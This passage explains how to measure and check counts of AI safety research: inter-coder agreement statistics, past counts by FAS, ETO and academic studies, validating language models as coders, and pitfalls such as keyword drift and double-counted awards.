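Practice improves agreement when the coding rule is sound. In *ReasoningShield*, three experts separately labelled 50 practice samples and reached 0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more coders. They discussed their differences until the figure rose to 0.80, then labelled the main data. Grant coders can do the same, as long as they calculate the published figure on awards they haven't discussed.

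### When Krippendorff's alpha fits better

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders who both code every item, and its basic form treats all disagreements as equally serious. That form often doesn't suit a large grant count, where five people may share the work in changing pairs. The weights are also ordered, so a split between "principal" and "not targeted" is worse than one between "principal" and "significant".

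Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of coders, missing answers and ordered codes. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the invented awards, alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.482, or about 0.59, so the choice of measure makes little difference with two coders and a yes-or-no question.

It mattered more in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), where 16 volunteers scored how thoroughly AI developers and others had evaluated models. The pairs of annotators varied from item to item and the scores were ordered, so the researchers used alpha. Alpha was 0.75 on one set of 140 items and 0.83 on another of 250. The two annotators' scores matched exactly in 85.4% of cases and were within one point in 96.2%, figures that most readers will find easier to understand than an alpha.

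"Cannot tell" doesn't belong on an ordered scale, because a coder who can't identify the type of system isn't placing the award halfway between counting and not counting. The analyst should test agreement on that question separately, with unordered codes.

### Earlier counts of grants

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, made a count similar to the one this analyst is attempting. For *Trust Issues*, its researchers searched awards from NSF's computing directorate for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, using broad keywords such as "machine learning". They drew 100 awards at random from each year's results, about a tenth of the total, and sorted all 500 by hand using their titles and abstracts.

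FAS is also the only earlier count here that started from one of the three documents. It relied mainly on NIST's list of seven characteristics, but reduced them to four groups: interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy. These groups are close to the broad NIST reading, without accountability and transparency. Because FAS merged robustness with safety, nobody can extract the narrow reading from its figures.

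It estimates that trustworthy AI received about 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI funding each year. Including projects with a secondary trustworthy-AI aim, the share over the period was roughly 18%. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy rose from under 1% to over 6% according to the findings, but from 0.1% to about 5% according to the summary.

FAS warns that these figures are rough. With at most 100 relevant awards a year, a share of 12% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the sample is too small to show a modest trend. A 2% share may represent one or two awards. FAS doesn't mention a second coder in its account of the sorting, but it published the sample with its codes, so another analyst could recode the 500 awards and calculate kappa.

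The count also supports classifying awards individually. FAS estimated that NSF's programmes devoted to trustworthy AI receive around $20 million a year, about 2.5% of the nearly $800 million that goes to AI research. The FAS figure covers the whole agency, so its denominator differs from the count's, but most of the gap between the two shares probably comes from relevant awards in programmes with other names.

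Larger grant counts tend to measure AI as a whole. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed US grants that began after 2016, including trends in AI grants, and warned that agencies report their grant data very unevenly. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) found that 9,363 of 58,746 NIH projects (15.9%) involved AI. Applying FAS's 10% to 15% to the NIH count would not give a safety total, because most NIH projects that use AI are about medical questions.

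### Earlier counts of papers

The other counts cover publications, and each has its own definition. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has the largest. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition includes robustness, explainability and bias in both narrow and general systems, and excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. Public policy research is less likely to qualify.

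ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. ETO then trained a classifier to apply the definition to its full collection of English-language AI articles. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the classifier found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

ETO's *Documentation* reports 75% agreement on 256 of the articles, which other CSET researchers coded independently. Such figures are rare in this literature. ETO doesn't state whether the 75% is corrected for chance. With raw agreement of 75%, kappa would be 0.50 if both coders marked half the articles as relevant, and about 0.22 if both marked only a fifth.

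The classifier also makes errors. On test articles, 73.1% of those it flagged were relevant (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the relevant ones (its recall). If those rates held for all 45,000 articles, about 12,000, or roughly one in four, would be irrelevant, and about 8,000 relevant ones would be missing. These errors partly cancel, so the true total would be near 41,000. The real precision could be lower, because ETO chose its labelled articles partly from safety-related venues. Where relevant articles are rarer, false positives make up a larger share of those flagged.

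Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, read fewer papers more closely. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They ended the search on 1 November 2023 and also followed references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of 2,783 candidates and read each in full. To be included, a paper had to state a need for safe AI and offer something beyond one narrow application, a rule that would probably exclude the DePaul project.

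Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that safety research covers a wide range of practical problems, most commonly noise and outliers in data. The search terms helped produce that ranking, since statisticians use "robust" for methods that tolerate outliers, while papers on bias or privacy were found only if they also used one of the three word stems. The two researchers acknowledge some annotator bias but expect its effect to be minimal, given the number of papers. However, a large sample averages out only random errors and does not correct an annotator's consistent bias.

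Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI from five companies and six US universities. Their definition covers technical and policy research, before and after a product's release, and includes bias and privacy. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a much narrower definition that covers only technical work on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, of which 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% about models' internal workings. None of their 11 categories covers bias or privacy.

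| Count | What it covers | Bias | Privacy | Agreement figure in its methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAS | NSF computing awards, fiscal years 2018–2022 | In | In | None | 10–15% of AI funding |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | In | Mostly out | 75% on 256 articles | About 45,000 articles, 2% of AI research |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Mostly peer-reviewed papers, to November 2023 | Only if a search word matched | Only if a search word matched | None | 383 papers |
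| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, January 2020 to March 2025 | In | In | None | 1,178 papers, 12.5% of the set |
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | No category | No category | None | 80 papers |

The percentages in the last column aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. FAS divided by one directorate's AI funding, ETO by the world's English-language AI articles, and Strauss and colleagues by the generative AI output of a few leading institutions. The counts also aren't fully independent, because Strauss and colleagues reused company papers that Delaney and colleagues had collected.

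### Language models as coders

Several of these teams used a language model, which can read abstracts far faster than a person. Strauss and colleagues had an OpenAI model check whether each paper that passed a keyword search was about safety, then assign it to one of eight categories with a written justification. Delaney and colleagues sorted their papers by hand, used a model to check the categories, and changed some of them as a result. ETO uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for articles on large language models and chip design, but not for those on safety. The model summarises each abstract in one sentence and then classifies the summary. The NIH study used a model with human guidance to analyse what the projects do.

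There is little direct evidence on how well these models match human coders on safety grants. Strauss and colleagues report no comparison with human readers in their methods, although their model removed about two-thirds of the papers that the keyword search had returned. A model may do well on this task, but an analyst would need to show this for her own codebook and awards.

She can start with a few hundred awards that two people have already coded independently, leaving out any she used while writing the prompt. She calculates kappa between the model and each person. If kappa is 0.70 between the two people and 0.68 between the model and each of them, the model is doing about as well as a third coder would. If the model's kappa is 0.45, a person needs to check its codes. Running the same model twice doesn't replace the second person, since both runs are likely to repeat the same mistakes.

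When the model disagrees with an existing label, the label may be wrong. *Paved with True Intents* reports that when people relabeled prompts a safety filter had supposedly misclassified, 27.5% got the opposite of their original label. Someone should reread the abstract before scoring the model as wrong.

An analyst can't correct a total using kappa alone. Suppose a model marks 400 of 2,000 awards as safety research, and she checks 100 marked awards and 100 unmarked ones. She finds that 80 of the marked awards are correct and that 10 of the unmarked ones should have counted. The model was therefore right about roughly 320 awards and missed about 160 of the other 1,600, so the better estimate is 480. The number of missed awards is the less certain figure, because 10 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%, or roughly 80 to 280 missed awards. She should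 therefore spend most of her checking time on the unmarked awards.

The model should follow the same rules as a person. It should be able to answer "cannot tell", and it should quote the words it relied on so that a text search can confirm they appear in the abstract. ETO's two-step method would need care here, because a one-sentence summary could easily omit the detail that shows a system is narrow. The analyst should also save the prompt and the exact model version. Strauss and colleagues name o3-mini in their main text and o4-mini in the appendix for what seems to be the same check, so a reader can't be sure which to rerun.

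### Signs of a faulty count

Applicants learn which words a funder likes. If the share of abstracts containing "trustworthy" doubles in the year after a new call for proposals, the analyst should compare the plans of 20 researchers who won awards both before and after the call. If their aims are the same, the increase comes from a change in wording. FAS recommended that NSF ask every AI applicant to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI. That might improve the research, but if the answers appeared in the abstracts, a keyword count would rise sharply in the first year.

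Many abstracts describe efforts to include researchers from under-represented groups. FAS sensibly left these efforts out of its fairness category because they concern who does the research rather than how a model behaves.

Applicants can also drop a term without changing their research. One who thinks "equity" has become a liability may describe the same debiasing project as work on accuracy across user groups, and a keyword count would wrongly show a cut in equity research. Language models could add to the problem by making abstracts sound alike. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examines their use at key stages of NSF and NIH funding.

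A keyword search for "safety" picks up projects that use AI to make something else safe, such as a bridge, a food supply or a road junction. ETO's definition excludes these, giving AI for crime prevention as an example. Related words such as "control", "testing" and "evaluation" are just as broad. Strauss and colleagues' first pass accepted any paper with a term like these in its title or abstract, which is why so many failed the second check. Keyword searches also miss relevant awards, since a project on jailbreaks may never mention safety. Reading 50 awards that matched and 50 that didn't will show how common both problems are.

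The search can also fail for reasons unrelated to its search terms. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their study after faulty code excluded relevant papers. An analyst can guard against this by listing ten awards that must appear in any sensible count and checking that they are in the results before she classifies anything.

When agencies share the cost of an award, each may list it in full. If a $10 million award appears in two databases and the analyst adds both records, the total will be $10 million too high. Duplicates usually have the same title, lead researcher and dates, but matching records aren't always duplicates. The linked Utah and Virginia awards are separate money for one project, so the analyst should add the amounts but count the project once.

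Earlier counts handled shared papers in two ways. ETO's *Documentation* explains that an article by authors in Texas and Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan, so the country totals add up to more articles than exist. Strauss and colleagues gave each institution a fraction instead. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half a paper. Their 1,178 papers count as 693 under this method, because the rest of the credit goes to institutions outside the study. Fractions are safer for counting money, provided the records show each funder's share.

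A new edition of a dataset can create an apparent trend, and ETO's figures probably contain an example. In its data for 2018 to 2023, 30% of AI safety articles had an American author. In its data for 2019 to 2024, the share is 21%. A reader could easily read this as the United States losing almost a third of its share in a year.

The article counts make that hard to believe. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American articles, but the newer edition has 11,829. The newer edition only replaces 2018 with 2024, and ETO's newer data show American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the total should have gone up. ETO doesn't give a cause for the fall. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields, and one or both may explain it.

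Switching between editions of the International AI Safety Report can create a false trend in the same way, and so can correcting a database's old records. An analyst without time to recode every year should code at least one year both ways and print the difference beside the chart.
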